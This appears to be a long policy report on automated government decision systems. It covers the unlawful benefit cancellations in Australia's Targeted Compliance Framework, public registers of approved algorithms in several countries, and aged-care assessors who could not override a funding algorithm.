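| Zone | How a person enters it | What can happen there | How a person returns to green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Everyone starts here | A missed obligation without a valid reason brings a demerit | |
| Warning | First demerit | After three demerits the person's employment services provider checks whether the requirements are suitable; after five, Services Australia does | Six months of meeting every requirement, or a finding that the person was not capable of meeting them |
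| Penalty | Services Australia finds, after the fifth demerit, that the person can meet the requirements | First failure: loss of one week's payment. Second: loss of two weeks'. Third: cancellation, four weeks without payment and a new application | Three months of meeting every requirement |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that people on the main unemployment payment are already below the poverty line, so cancellation can be catastrophic for them.

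### "Must" becomes "may"

When somebody in the Penalty Zone misses another obligation, a Services Australia officer decides whether they had a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, if they had none, the secretary of the department "must" impose the penalty under the law. The software applied the same rule by cancelling the payment when an officer recorded a third failure.

An amending act that took effect on 8 April 2022 replaced "must" with "may". An officer who found no reasonable excuse now also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response to the person's failure. In the explanatory memorandum that accompanied the bill in parliament, the government gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

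The agencies changed neither the software nor their instructions to staff. Officers went on recording failures, and the system cancelled payments as soon as they did. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the software gave officers no way to make the decision the new law required, and that officers did not try to make it. By the time DEWR's secretary paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024, 964 people had lost their payments unlawfully. By the Ombudsman's account, an officer took part in each cancellation but decided only what the old law had required. DEWR gave Deloitte no records of human decisions, so Deloitte could not find evidence of even that involvement.

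The deeming provision in section 6A could not make the cancellations valid, because it treats someone as having made the decision but not as having given it the consideration that the amended law required.

DEWR argued that the amendment was not meant to change anything. It said staff already restored payments quickly when they accepted an excuse shortly after a cancellation, and the new wording would give that practice a firmer legal basis. The explanatory memorandum partly supports DEWR, because it said that no changes to processes were expected. But it also said that officials could withhold a penalty that was "not the appropriate response", which requires a judgement about what is appropriate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman relied on the words parliament had enacted, which gave officials broad discretion whatever DEWR had intended. People who maintain software are safer doing the same, because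 a memorandum can help a court interpret a statute but does not replace it.

### How the question got lost

DEWR's policy team gave the instructions for the amendment, and its legal team drafted it. DEWR later told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the policy staff had thought the lawyers understood how the process worked, including the automation. DEWR said the lawyers had never designed the new wording to support automated decisions, and had thought the policy staff understood what it implied. The policy staff knew that the software cancelled payments by itself, but nobody connected this with the lawyers' knowledge that "may" called for a judgement.

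Services Australia came closest to doing so. In April 2021 DEWR emailed the agency a draft of the bill, described the change from "must" to "may" as added flexibility, and said it did not want to change policies or processes at that stage. Services Australia asked for more detail about the missing "must" and wrote that it was "critically important" to meet. They met four days later, on 27 April.

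DEWR then sent another email repeating that the bill would support existing processes without changing them. The email said that, as DEWR understood it, Services Australia had identified no effects on its own work, and that the agencies could reassess if any came up later. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again, and Services Australia could not produce a record of its own analysis. The government introduced the bill a month after the meeting.

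To answer Services Australia properly, DEWR would have had to find out what the software did after an officer recorded a failure. The email instead explained what DEWR intended, which Services Australia had not asked. DEWR had some excuse, because the amendment was a small part of a large bill that officials were preparing in a hurry, and DEWR also consulted the Attorney-General's Department. But other departments could not have known about the automatic cancellation unless DEWR told them, and DEWR gave the Commonwealth Ombudsman no evidence that it had.

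### Why the quality checks passed

Quality checks at both agencies missed the error. DEWR tested each new version of the software against the business rules, but those rules still required the system to cancel, so the software passed. DEWR also reviewed demerits and the guidance for staff, but these reviews covered how people made individual decisions, not whether the software followed the law.

Services Australia's checkers asked whether legislation supported each decision. But the agency believed automatic cancellations were lawful, so a checker who came across one would have had no reason to mark it as wrong. A special team investigated cases in which somebody had come to serious harm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman doubts that this team would have noticed the problem either, because it looked for signs of poor administration and the cancellations followed the agency's procedure.

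One well-chosen test would have helped more than a larger sample, because a checker who applies the old rule will get the same wrong answer however many files they check. The test could use the case of a person who misses a morning appointment without a reasonable excuse but attends in the afternoon. A tester who had read only the amended section would write "an officer decides whether to cancel" as the correct result. The software would fail the test because it would cancel at once.

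Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman is unsure whether DEWR should have stopped at the first warning, but concludes that it knew enough to act once it had the draft. By continuing the cancellations, DEWR left the risk with job seekers. It did not tell the Ombudsman's office until late November, nearly five months after the pause.

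### The missing Digital Protections Framework

The same amending act required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework as a safeguard. This legal instrument was to cover natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility in digital employment services. DEWR drafted the framework and consulted on it during 2022 and 2023, but did not put it in place. After the royal commission on Robodebt reported in July 2023, the secretary postponed it to keep it consistent with the government-wide rules that the Attorney-General's Department was preparing.

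More than three years after the act, there was still no framework. Parliament had set no deadline, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman did not accept the delay as reasonable, because the secretary could have made the instrument and revised it later.

It is less clear that the framework would have saved anyone's payment. The draft required reasonable steps to ensure quality checks on the design of automated processes, and the Ombudsman thinks properly developed safeguards of this kind could have reduced the risk. But DEWR said the draft mostly put existing protections into law, and those protections had missed the error.

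### What Deloitte found in the code

DEWR commissioned Deloitte in December 2024 to find out whether the whole framework worked as law and policy required. Deloitte compared 368 business rules with the law, the policy and the code. It rated 83 as fully met, meaning the rule had a clear basis in law or policy and the code carried it out as specified. It rated 192 as partially met and 62 as not met. It could find no evidence either way for the remaining 31.

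These figures do not show that 285 rules were unlawful. Deloitte warns that the comparison was partly subjective because the documentation was so poor.

In August 2025 critics pointed out that the first version of Deloitte's report cited works that did not exist. According to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*, Deloitte issued a new version that disclosed its use of generative AI and maintained that the errors did not affect the findings. Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR's secretary in a letter of 14 October. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) states that a further corrected version replaced the second on 3 February 2026. The false citations are a good reason to distrust the report's account of the academic literature. They matter less for its interviews and its inspection of the code, although Deloitte also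 used a generative AI tool to help assess whether the code could be matched to its requirements. The 368-rule comparison remains in the February version.

Staff told Deloitte that no register linked the criteria in the statute to the business rules or the code. DEWR had lists of business rules, but they mixed rules about people with rules that kept the software running. To explain why the system had penalised somebody, staff had to work backwards from the code and the case records.

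The code was hard to follow too. Programmers often hard-coded changes, writing them directly into the program instead of the part of the system built to hold the rules. They also made emergency fixes that bypassed the planned design. These fixes are quick, but they leave another copy of a rule in the program, and the next programmer may change one copy and miss the other. Automated tests covered less than half of some key parts of the code. DEWR had written procedures for testing and for approving changes, but staff did not apply them consistently. Deloitte attributes these problems partly to a lack of maintenance funding.

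Three incidents came to light between July 2023 and May 2024:

| Found | What went wrong | People affected | Origin, according to Deloitte |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Two faults kept people in the Penalty Zone too long | 1,165 | The original design of 2018 |
| February 2024 | A repair of those faults kept people in the zone after the removal of a demerit | 73 | The repair |
| May 2024 | People entered the zone before Services Australia had finished assessing whether they could meet their requirements | 88 | The original design of 2018 |

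Deloitte objects to calling the 2018 problems "defects". The programs ran as their designers had specified, but the designers had misunderstood what the law and policy required.

The sources disagree about the largest incident. Deloitte reports that its two faults operated undetected from July 2018 until July 2023. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's timeline, DEWR's IT staff identified one fault in April 2020, and the other arose from policy changes in December 2020, so it would not have been part of the original design. If the Ombudsman's dates are right, DEWR's IT staff knew about the first fault three years before the department's assurance staff discovered that it was causing wrongful penalties.

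DEWR also had trouble stopping the system. On 24 September 2024 it paused cancellations under a separate section of the law, which applied to people who had not got back in touch within four weeks. But the software cancelled another 45 people's payments between October and December. An order to pause changes the approved limits, so the code has to be updated, as with any other change. Somebody must find every module that can cancel a payment, disable it and check that it has stopped.

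DEWR's policy documents described human involvement before the system penalised anyone. A departmental document listed 41 key decisions, 30 of which a computer made alone. Deloitte reports that in May 2025 senior officials responsible for the programme were still unaware that the system did not follow the policy, although the secretary had already acknowledged the problems in public.

Deloitte nevertheless argued against suspending the whole framework. The three incidents affected 1,326 people over five years, while the system processed about 640,000 cases a month. Deloitte put the error rate below 0.01%, compared with 5% to 6.5% when people process data by hand. That comparison favors the software. It counts only detected errors, and most of the monthly cases involve people who were in no danger of a cancellation. The human rate comes from research on spreadsheets. The calculation also leaves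 out the 964 unlawful cancellations. The error rate for that kind of decision was 100% if the Ombudsman is right that officers never exercised the new discretion.

Deloitte considers the missing links between law, policy and code by far the most important cause of the framework's problems. That explanation is persuasive for faults that lasted for years because nobody had a clear statement of what the code should do. But a traceability record alone might not have protected the 964. Staff who believed that the amendment changed nothing could have updated the date in the relevant row and left the rest unchanged. The record would have helped mainly by putting "the secretary may cancel" next to "the system cancels", where a lawyer who knew nothing about the automation could see both.

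### How the agencies replied

DEWR accepted all of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's recommendations. It agreed that neither the 2018 launch nor the 2022 changes had properly translated the law and policy into decisions and software. It also conceded that responsibility for checking was split between its legal, policy and operational staff. It set up a programme with its own staff to correct this, and began to review the affected decisions and pay compensation. The Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, examines this process.

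Services Australia accepted the five recommendations that concerned it. It promised a protocol with DEWR setting out each agency's role in preparing legislation, including who considers the effect on automated systems. It also promised training for staff who make these decisions. Cancellations and reductions would stay on hold until both agencies were sure such decisions were lawful.

### A checklist for a change in the law

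The failures in Australia suggest what an official should do on learning that the law behind an automated system is about to change:

1. Compare the old and new texts word by word. List every change to a duty, a power, a definition, a time limit or an exception, even if the policy team says that nothing will change in practice.
2. Use the traceability record to find each business rule, module and test that depends on the amended text. If there is no record, have programmers search the code and start one.
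3. Have a programmer show the lawyers, policy staff and caseworkers what the software does, step by step, with a realistic case.
4. Ask a lawyer who did not draft the amendment to work out the correct results for a set of test cases from the new text alone.
5. Run those cases through the existing software. Investigate every result that differs from the lawyer's.
6. Answer questions from other agencies in a signed note that names the modules and tests behind the answer. "No impact" needs as much evidence as any other answer.
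7. Decide which version of the law applies to cases that are already under way on the starting date.
8. If the new code will not be ready in time, switch off the affected function and give the cases to staff. Check over the following days that it has really stopped.
9. Get a new approval for any parameter that changes, update the traceability record, and set a date for replacing any temporary fix.

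Suppose parliament amends the invented Benefits Act so that, from 1 July, income no longer includes bonuses. One recipient reported $20,000 and her employer reported $23,000, including a $3,000 bonus. Under the old law the gap is 15%, and she receives a demand if the resulting debt is $500 or less. Under the new law there is no gap, so the lawyer in step 4 writes "no demand", and the software fails the test in step 5.

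The programmers then discover that the tax authority sends only one total for each person, so they cannot subtract the bonus. The office must get more detailed data before July or have caseworkers ask recipients about bonuses. It must also decide how to treat a 12-month period that began in January, half of which falls under the old definition. An official who had asked only whether the change was easy to program might not have learned of these problems until June.

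### Rules as code

Supporters of "rules as code" want governments to publish a version of a rule that a computer can run, alongside the ordinary text and ideally while officials are still drafting it. Agencies could then build on one official translation instead of each making their own.

The approach has worked on laws that amount to calculations. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) presented Catala, a programming language for statutes. Lawyers and programmers go through the text together and place each piece of code beside the passage it implements, so the program also serves as a record tracing the code to the law. Coding the rules for French family benefits in Catala revealed an error in the official software.

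Writing legislation as code has not removed the need for interpretation. In *Converting Copyright Legislation into Machine-Executable Code* (2021), Witt, Huggins and colleagues asked legally trained people to code the same parts of Australian copyright law. Their versions were more alike when they agreed on the key terms beforehand, but they still interpreted the law differently. A government that publishes official code therefore has to pick one reading, perhaps before any court has considered the question.

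Adding a lawyer to the team does not guarantee that it will interpret the law correctly either. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn a bankruptcy statute into software. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six also included legal experts. Even with the experts, most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, often by applying a harsher standard than the law did, and the participants did not notice.

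None of these studies followed a working benefits system through years of amendments, which is where the Australian agencies failed. Official code also cannot exercise discretion, and at most can stop and pass the case to an officer. If DEWR had had to publish its 2022 amendment as code, somebody would have had to decide whether the code should stop for an officer or cancel the payment automatically. That choice might have exposed the misunderstanding between the policy staff and the lawyers. But a programmer told by DEWR that no processes would change could just as easily have chosen automatic cancellation, and the official code would then have contained the mistake.

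## Keeping a register of what was approved

A traceability record helps a programmer who already knows which system to examine, but a new secretary of the invented benefits office may not even know which systems are deciding cases in her name. A register lets her find them and see who is responsible for each one. If the register is good enough, she can also check a system against its approval and end the approval when the reason for it no longer applies.

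Most published registers list which systems exist, roughly what each one does and a contact address, but not what an official permitted the system to do.

### Three layers of record

A complete register has three layers, and an office can have any one of them without the others:

| Layer | What the benefits office would keep | What an official can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| List of systems | The name, purpose and owner of the income-matching system | Find out that it exists and whom to ask |
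| Approval documents | The secretary's signed table of parameters, with reasons, legal basis and end date | See what the system may do and who allowed it |
| History of parameter values | Every value of the tolerance and the recovery limit, with dates and approvers | Work out whether a decision on a given day was within the approved limits |

Finland's deployment decisions are approval documents that leave out the thresholds. Software teams often have a record of the thresholds without the approval, because their version-control system, which stores every past version of the code, shows when somebody changed 10% to 5% but usually not whether anyone with the authority to approve the change had done so.

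### Australia's search for its own automated decisions

In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) tested whether an ordinary person could find out which federal agencies automate decisions. It first had to establish which agencies the law allowed to do so. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* identifies 64 statutes with provisions allowing automated decisions, covering 23 agencies. Brennan and colleagues had counted 46 provisions as of 2024, so the number of legal powers varies by source.

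The OAIC then searched the 23 agencies' websites. Australian law requires agencies to publish their "operational information", which includes the rules and practices they use to make decisions about the public, and the OAIC considers automation part of that. It found:

- four agencies (17%) that disclosed that they automate decisions
- nine (39%) that mentioned automation without confirming that they use it
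- ten (43%) that did not mention it
- none that had published guidelines or a policy on it

The four were the tax office, Services Australia, and the veterans' and health departments. Even they did not explain clearly how they used automation.

An agency that says nothing about automation is not necessarily hiding it, because it may have the power to automate and never use it. The OAIC did not ask the agencies, and relied on web searches for phrases such as "automated decision". It reports outside evidence of automation at two agencies besides the four, but its agency-by-agency results record such evidence for three. One was a regulator that stated on its website that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement can still be true, since a fee calculator need not involve AI, but someone who read only the statement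 would have missed the automation.

The OAIC recommended that agencies publish the statutes that let them automate, the types of automation they use, the decisions involved and their policies. An agency could publish all of this without disclosing a threshold or naming anyone who approved a system. The royal commission on Robodebt had asked for more, including business rules that independent experts could examine. Mondaq reports that from 10 December 2026 a separate privacy law will require agencies to list in their privacy policies the kinds of important decisions about individuals that software makes or largely determines. These entries will add to the list of systems without recording who approved them or what was approved.

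### The American inventory and memorandum M-25-21

The US government requires much more of its agencies, which must list their uses of AI every year for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, and publish most of the list. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the latest total at 3,611 uses, up 105% from 1,757 the year before, and reports that agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%, because agencies added to the 2024 list after the 1,757 count.

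The current duties come from a memorandum by OMB's director, numbered M-25-21. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, calls a use high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. For such a use, the agency must:

- test the AI before deployment and write an impact assessment
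- monitor its performance and train the staff who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to do this or stop using the AI. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, but must confirm each waiver every year and publish a summary of it.

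The impact assessment comes closest to an approval document. It must include a schedule for reassessment, comments from a reviewer who did not work on the system, and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. Little of this appears in the inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field an agency may have to fill in, including the purpose, outputs, supplier and starting date. For a deployed high-impact use, the agency also states whether it has completed an impact assessment. The list has no field for the person who signed the assessment, any threshold or an expiry date.

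Many agencies have not filled in the fields that do exist. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact entries lacked some of the required information about safeguards. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that, around the April deadline, the Department of Veterans Affairs completed the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses and withdrew four others from operation. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among the agencies that had published no update.

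The FBI, part of the Department of Justice, had listed 50 AI uses in January. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the bureau's chief AI officer later spoke of 139 approved uses, and that a spokesperson said the additional approvals would appear in the next annual inventory. The bureau evidently counts its approvals internally, so part of the gap exists because agencies need to publish the list only once a year.

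Homeland Security's July update to its AI inventory shows why a register needs a history, because the new file did not show that anything had been deleted. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared it with the January version. Customs and Border Protection had decided that an identity tool for travellers was no longer high-impact, gave no reason, and erased the safeguard information it had entered. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate tool from operation back to a pilot, which can exempt it from the safeguards, and deleted its safeguard information too. An entry for a tool that sorted travellers' questions was missing altogether.

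### Britain, the Netherlands and California

Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies fill in a template for each algorithmic tool, recording its senior responsible owner, supplier, role in the decision, data and risks. This makes it a better record of ownership than the American inventory. The government introduced the standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that departments and other bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards take their count of at least 55 government systems from a register that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, compiled from outside government. The government should publish at least as many systems as a charity can find, although the two lists differ in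 scope.

The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The register covers simple rule-based algorithms as well as AI, and municipalities contribute to it. It held several hundred descriptions by 2024, but that count didn't show how many systems were missing. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations what AI they had. They named 433 systems, some of them still experiments. Only 5% of these, about 22, were in the register, as publication was not yet required by law.

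A 2023 California law required the state's Department of Technology to compile an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. These are systems that assist or replace human discretion in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on jobs, health care or criminal justice. Nearly 200 state bodies responded, and none reported a high-risk system. CalMatters, a news organisation that covers the state government, disputed this in 2025. It pointed out that the prison department scores inmates on how likely they are to reoffend. It also reported that the unemployment agency had suspended 1.1 million claims in 2020 after software flagged them as suspicious, and that at least 600,000 of them later proved legitimate.

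The unemployment case predates the law, so it does not prove that anyone gave a false answer. The prison scores are harder to explain, because the definition includes systems that only assist with decisions. The state's chief technology officer told CalMatters that he knew only what the agencies reported. An inventory made this way does not show whether an agency has no high-risk systems or prefers not to label them high-risk.

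### A stocktake inside one ministry

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, which pays most of the country's benefits, tried to identify its automated decisions in an internal stocktake. Vowles (2021) reported on the stocktake to the ministry's leaders in a memo, *Automated decision-making in MSD*, and proposed a central register that the ministry would publish every year. Under a draft standard attached to the memo, a specialist team would have checked each approved process at least once every three years. The ministry would also have had to publish how many decisions of each type it automates, a figure that agencies do not have to report for the American inventory.

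The stocktake was deliberately shallow. Vowles argued that it only had to name the processes that contain automation, without recording whether the computer decided in step 3 or step 15. This made the work manageable and allowed the ministry to start applying its standard sooner. But the draft standard also prohibited automating any decision that requires discretion, and enforcing that requires knowing what happens at each step. In Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, for example, the whole problem lay in the step after an officer recorded a third failure.

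The stocktake did not yet cover student support or all of housing, and the memo warned that the register and the checks would probably need more staff. The ministry withheld the stocktake's results when it publicly released the memo.

### Why registers stay incomplete

M-25-21 does not count a system as AI if people wrote all of its rules, so the invented benefits office could send out 200,000 automated decisions a year without appearing in the American inventory. A penalty system like the Targeted Compliance Framework could be left out too. The high-impact category is narrower still, because it covers only AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision, and an agency can say that a person also looked at the case. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then ruled out, often for this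 reason. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

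Rules can also leave out old systems. Canada's directive originally applied only to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. Such a cut-off spares officials from reconstructing documents that may never have existed, but it exempts the systems whose approval records are most likely to be lost. When rules do cover old systems, the paperwork can be missing. America's tax agency had 225 AI uses on its list, and its inspector general examined five high-impact ones. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data quality tests, although staff said they had done the tests.

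A supplier often holds the settings. Brookings found that contractors worked on 72% of the deployed American uses whose developers are known. Records law may not help. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* explains that American agencies must keep code and models written by them or for them, but need not keep commercial software unless they have significantly modified it. If the supplier then updates the product, the agency may be unable to show which version produced last year's decisions. NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, the memo behind that article, also lets agencies destroy some intermediary records once they have created the next one. An office should make sure that staff do not classify old threshold values as intermediary records.

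Staff turnover gradually makes a register less useful. If an entry gives one person's name and email address, those details become useless when that person leaves, and the successor may not know that the entry exists. Entries should name a post instead, and anyone leaving that post should hand over its entries. Many American agencies also lack the permanent identification numbers that OMB requires, so nobody can be sure whether a renamed entry refers to the same system.

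Very little happens to an agency that fails to report. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, two months late, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. Under M-25-21, an agency must stop using high-impact AI that lacks the safeguards, which is a serious consequence. But each agency applies this requirement to itself, and the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person affected by an unlisted system cannot enforce it. The OAIC did not even name the agencies that had failed to disclose automation.

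### The paperwork objection

Critics of registers can argue that officials will fill in the fields and change nothing, and there is good evidence for this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noticed that the FBI's public entry for one tool described the output only as "text". EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that Congress's audit office found the required information in Homeland Security's inventory, although the entries contain little about how well the immigration tools perform. An agency can evidently comply while disclosing little. Registers also take up the time of people who could be testing the software.

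Still, the American deadline led Veterans Affairs to withdraw four uses, and the Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any that fell short. Outsiders could also use the lists to catch changes that agencies had not announced. Although the entries were thin, Brookings matched more than 1,000 of them across two years of lists and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the riskier category, including nine law enforcement tools at the Department of Justice.

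The objection is strongest against registers that nobody needs to do their job. An entry that officials write once a year for another department will become outdated. The benefits office could avoid this by having its software read the tolerance and the recovery limit from the register, and by refusing to install any change that lacks an approval number. A manager who wanted a different tolerance would then have to update the register first. The recorded value would be the one in use, although the written reasons would be no better and a careless official could still approve a bad number.

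A register is also easier to maintain if it leaves out trivial tools. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, such as transcribing meetings and sorting email. The benefits office should go further and reserve full entries for systems that make decisions about individual people.

### A register entry for the benefits office

The entry below follows the model approval from the invented office. The office has changed one threshold since the system started.

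| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and name | BO-014, income matching and small-debt recovery |
| Status | In operation since 1 March 2024 |
| What it decides | Whether someone was overpaid; demands repayment of up to $500 |
| People covered | Recipients with a single employer; about 200,000 decisions a year |
| Legal basis | Benefits Act ss 12, 40, 41 and 90 |
| Approval | No. 2024-07, signed by the secretary on 12 February 2024; amended by no. 2025-19 |
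| Owner | Director of debt operations; the head of benefits policy acts in the director's absence |
| Software | Built in house; business rules version 1.1 |
| Settings in force | Tolerance 12%; recovery limit $500; a reply within 28 days suspends recovery; stop if appeals overturn more than 2% of the year's decisions |
| Who can change a setting | Two programmers acting together, and only with an approval number |
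| How to stop it | The director orders a halt; programmers disable the demand module and check the next day's letters |
| Remedies | Reply to the letter, or appeal |
| Linked documents | Traceability record, test results, yearly file samples |
| Approval ends | 28 February 2027, unless the secretary renews it |

The office keeps past values in a separate table. Staff can add rows to it but cannot edit or delete the old ones, except to fill in the date on which a value ceased to apply:

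| Parameter | Value | In force | Approver | Reason | Expected effect | Rules version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 10% | 1 March 2024 to 31 May 2025 | Deputy secretary | In 2,000 old files, most gaps of this size came from the timing of pay | None recorded | 1.0 |
| Tolerance | 12% | From 1 June 2025 | Deputy secretary | In a random sample of 2,000 decisions, 60 had gaps between 10% and 12%, and 45 of those came from the timing of pay | 6,000 fewer demands and referrals a year | 1.1 |
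| Recovery limit | $500 | From 1 March 2024 | Secretary | Most recipients could repay this within three months | At most $100 million recovered a year | 1.0 and 1.1 |

The forecast comes from scaling up the sample. Sixty decisions in 2,000 is 3%, or 6,000 in a year of 200,000 decisions. About 4,500 of those would have rested only on pay dates. The stop rule would probably not have revealed the problem. Even if a quarter of those 4,500 people had appealed and won, they would have added only about 1,100 overturned decisions, and the limit is 4,000.

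Suppose a recipient reported $20,000 and her employer reported $22,200, a gap of 11%. If the office sent her a demand on 20 May 2025, the system was within its approved limits. If it sent the demand on 3 June, the system was outside them, perhaps because one module still contained the old figure. An official who could see only today's settings would wrongly conclude that the May demand broke the rules. If the official had only the original approval, the June demand would seem to be in order. The office also has to store the date and the rules version with every decision so that officials can apply the right row of the register.

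The recipient's May demand may still deserve a second look, because the sample suggests that three out of four gaps like hers were not real overpayments. The office can use the history table to find which months to search.

If the office publishes the 12% tolerance in the public version of the register, some people will learn how much income they can safely leave out. The New Zealand draft standard allowed the ministry to withhold criteria where publication would increase fraud. The benefits office could withhold the percentage on the same grounds and still publish the date of the change, the approver's post and whether the new value leads to more or fewer demands.

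## How staff come to defer to a system working within its limits

The register in the invented benefits office can show that a demand was within the approved limits on the day it went out, but not whether the caseworker who confirmed a $620 debt opened the payslips first. Caseworkers may let a wrong result through because the rules forbid them to change it, because they have no time to check, or because they trust the software more than it deserves.

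These causes can overlap in the same office. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, found that they did so in about 0.6% of cases. The explanations given were lack of time, fear of trouble with superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. Training on the computer's weaknesses might have helped to correct that belief, but it would not have given clerks more time.

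### Australian assessors who may not change the result

Australia's Support at Home program pays for services that let older people stay in their own homes. Since 1 November 2025, an assessor has had to interview each applicant and enter the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm then assigns the person one of eight funding levels, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, and an error of one level changes a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

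An assessor who thinks the level is wrong may not correct it. *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, includes the manual that contains this instruction. Staff could override the tool to recommend residential care or a short-term program such as end-of-life care, but they could not move somebody from, say, level 3 to level 4. The department planned to announce this edition of the manual on 31 October, the day before it took effect. In law, an official called an assessment delegate decides the level, but the rules require the delegate to use the algorithm, which leaves the delegate no choice about the result.

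The department had little evidence that it could safely do without human judgement. In 2023 it collected 22,002 trial assessments and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry assumed that a person might still make the final funding decision, and its review did not cover whether the system would work well enough without one. The firm also thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect anyone's funding.

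One argument for a fixed result is that two people with the same needs should get the same money, whichever assessor visits them. Another is the budget, since moving 10,000 people up one level would cost between A$53 million and A$200 million a year. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, who monitors the system, accepts that the tool is meant to make assessments consistent, but argues in *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) that many of the program's features, whatever their purpose, also ration access to care.

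Complaints rose quickly. A Senate inquiry heard of 834 requests for internal review. David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by an opposition member of parliament, cites department officials as reporting 989 in the first five months, against 170 in the whole of 2024-25. That is about fourteen times as many a month, but still only roughly 1% of all assessments if assessors kept up the previous year's pace of 200,000. These counts don't measure the error rate, since many people who receive a wrong result never ask for a review and some who ask have received the right one. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes.

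The department has put some of the blame on the assessors. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* quotes the independent MP Monique Ryan, who replied that the department had "missed the point". Careless interviews will produce bad results, but an assessor who has entered everything correctly and still gets an absurd result can change only the answers. If assessors start to exaggerate a client's needs to reach the level they think is right, the department will be refining its algorithm with false data.

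### The Ombudsman's report and the override bill

In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace the system's decisions, even when they judged a result clinically inappropriate, as EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports. The department had pointed to its 2023 trials and its consultations, but these concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Anderson also concluded that the department had misunderstood important parts of the rules it had itself created, and might still misunderstand them, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

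That last finding explains the staff's deference better than the software does. The department had said its manual clarified when staff "may override" the tool. If the people who wrote the rules were unsure what the rules allowed, assessors could not know whether they were obeying the law or only an instruction.

UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* adds that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. This slightly weakens the case for an override, because an override's value depends on the competence of the person using it.

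Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or establish how often it was wrong. He had received complaints about inappropriate outcomes, including one from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) rightly says that such a case is not a statistical evaluation. Anderson's report is still good evidence that nobody could correct a mistake.

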